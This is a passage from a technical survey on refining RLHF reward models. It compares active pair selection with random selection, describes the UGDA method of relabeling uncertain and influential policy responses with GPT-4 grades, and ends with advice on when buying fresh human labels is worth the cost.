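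Choosing the pairs whose winner the reward model is least sure of favors near ties, whose labels are noisy. Ensemble disagreement should avoid this, so Gleave and Irving tested how well it identified errors. They treated the predictions of a reward model trained on all the data as the true preference probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model. They also caution that they tested only summarization and chose from existing pairs, which may have been less informative than new ones.

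*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for DPO with fresh responses from policies of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave hardly better win rates than random selection and took about 20 times as long per update. It helped mainly when training was fragile. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and one safety reward model, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection left it unchanged. The study tested only one active selection rule, which picks prompts with varied responses and then pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, so it doesn't rule out the determinant method.

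The best choice also depends on the data and the model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) found that the dataset that worked best for one model worked worst for another. The paper also predicts that selection methods will perform alike when labels are very noisy.

### Relabeling uncertain and influential responses

*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines selection with retraining. Its method, Uncertainty-Gradient based Data Augmentation (UGDA), reuses the responses the policy produces during training.

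UGDA trains an ensemble of three LoRA reward models. It then uses PPO to optimize the policy for their mean score, recording the variance of the scores for each response. Of these responses, it keeps the half with the highest variance, and then the half of those with the greatest estimated influence on the policy.

The method estimates a response's influence by comparing the parameter update it would cause with the gradient of the policy's loss on good validation responses. If the two directions agree, training on the response should also improve the policy on the validation examples. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the two, weighted by the learning rate and summed over training checkpoints. To make this practical, random projection compresses each gradient to between 1,024 and 8,192 numbers.

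GPT-4 then grades the selected responses from 1 to 5. Each grade is converted to a reward using each reward model's own scores. Grade 1 becomes the score at the 20th percentile, grade 2 the score at the 40th, and so on up to the maximum for grade 5. Suppose a reward model gave a flattering answer a score of 2.8, GPT-4 grades the answer 2, and the model's 40th percentile is 0.3. The new target is 0.3 plus a little random noise, and training with squared error lowers the model's score toward it. The policy is then trained again with the refined ensemble. One weakness is that grade 5 becomes the highest reward the old model gave, which might itself be a large overestimate.

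The table shows average rewards from a 13-billion-parameter gold model on Anthropic's HH data, for proxy reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Responses relabeled | Helpful, 2B | Harmless, 2B | Helpful, 7B | Harmless, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| PPO with variance penalty | None | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Retraining on random responses | 25% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
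| UGDA | 25% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

UGDA also raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs from 62.3% to 69.3%, compared with 66.4% for retraining on random responses. Selecting by both uncertainty and influence was more effective than selecting by either alone.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the results vary greatly with the settings. In a separate test, keeping half at each step gave a harmlessness reward of 0.66 with the smaller reward models instead of 0.80, and other thresholds gave 0.31 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred UGDA's answers in 49% to 58% of direct comparisons with ordinary PPO and PPO's answers in 21% to 29%, but GPT-4 had also graded the training responses.

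UGDA's result is compatible with Gleave and Irving's because UGDA selects from the current policy's responses, doesn't rely on ensemble disagreement alone, and uses a grade for each response instead of a binary preference for each pair. Testing it on more datasets with several random seeds would show whether its selection method reliably beats random choice.

### When fresh labels are worth the cost

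At Lambert's prices, a round of 1,000 human comparisons costs at least $1,000. A tighter KL limit requires no labels, but it can only stop the policy nearer the peak reachable with the current reward model, while retraining can raise that peak. When Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL coefficient for ordinary PPO, the gold reward improved but stayed below that of their staged method.

A more pessimistic reward also reduces the need for new labels, but its benefit is less predictable. Sun and colleagues found that the variance penalty helped with the larger reward models and slightly hurt with the smaller ones. Unlike a penalty, a new label can show that an unfamiliar response deserves a high reward.

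A developer can start with early stopping and a moderate KL penalty, then label several hundred pairs of responses from the current policy. If retraining the reward model on some of these pairs clearly improves its accuracy on the rest, a larger batch is probably worth buying. Choosing pairs at random across varied prompts is a sensible default, and the developer should pool the new labels with the old ones.
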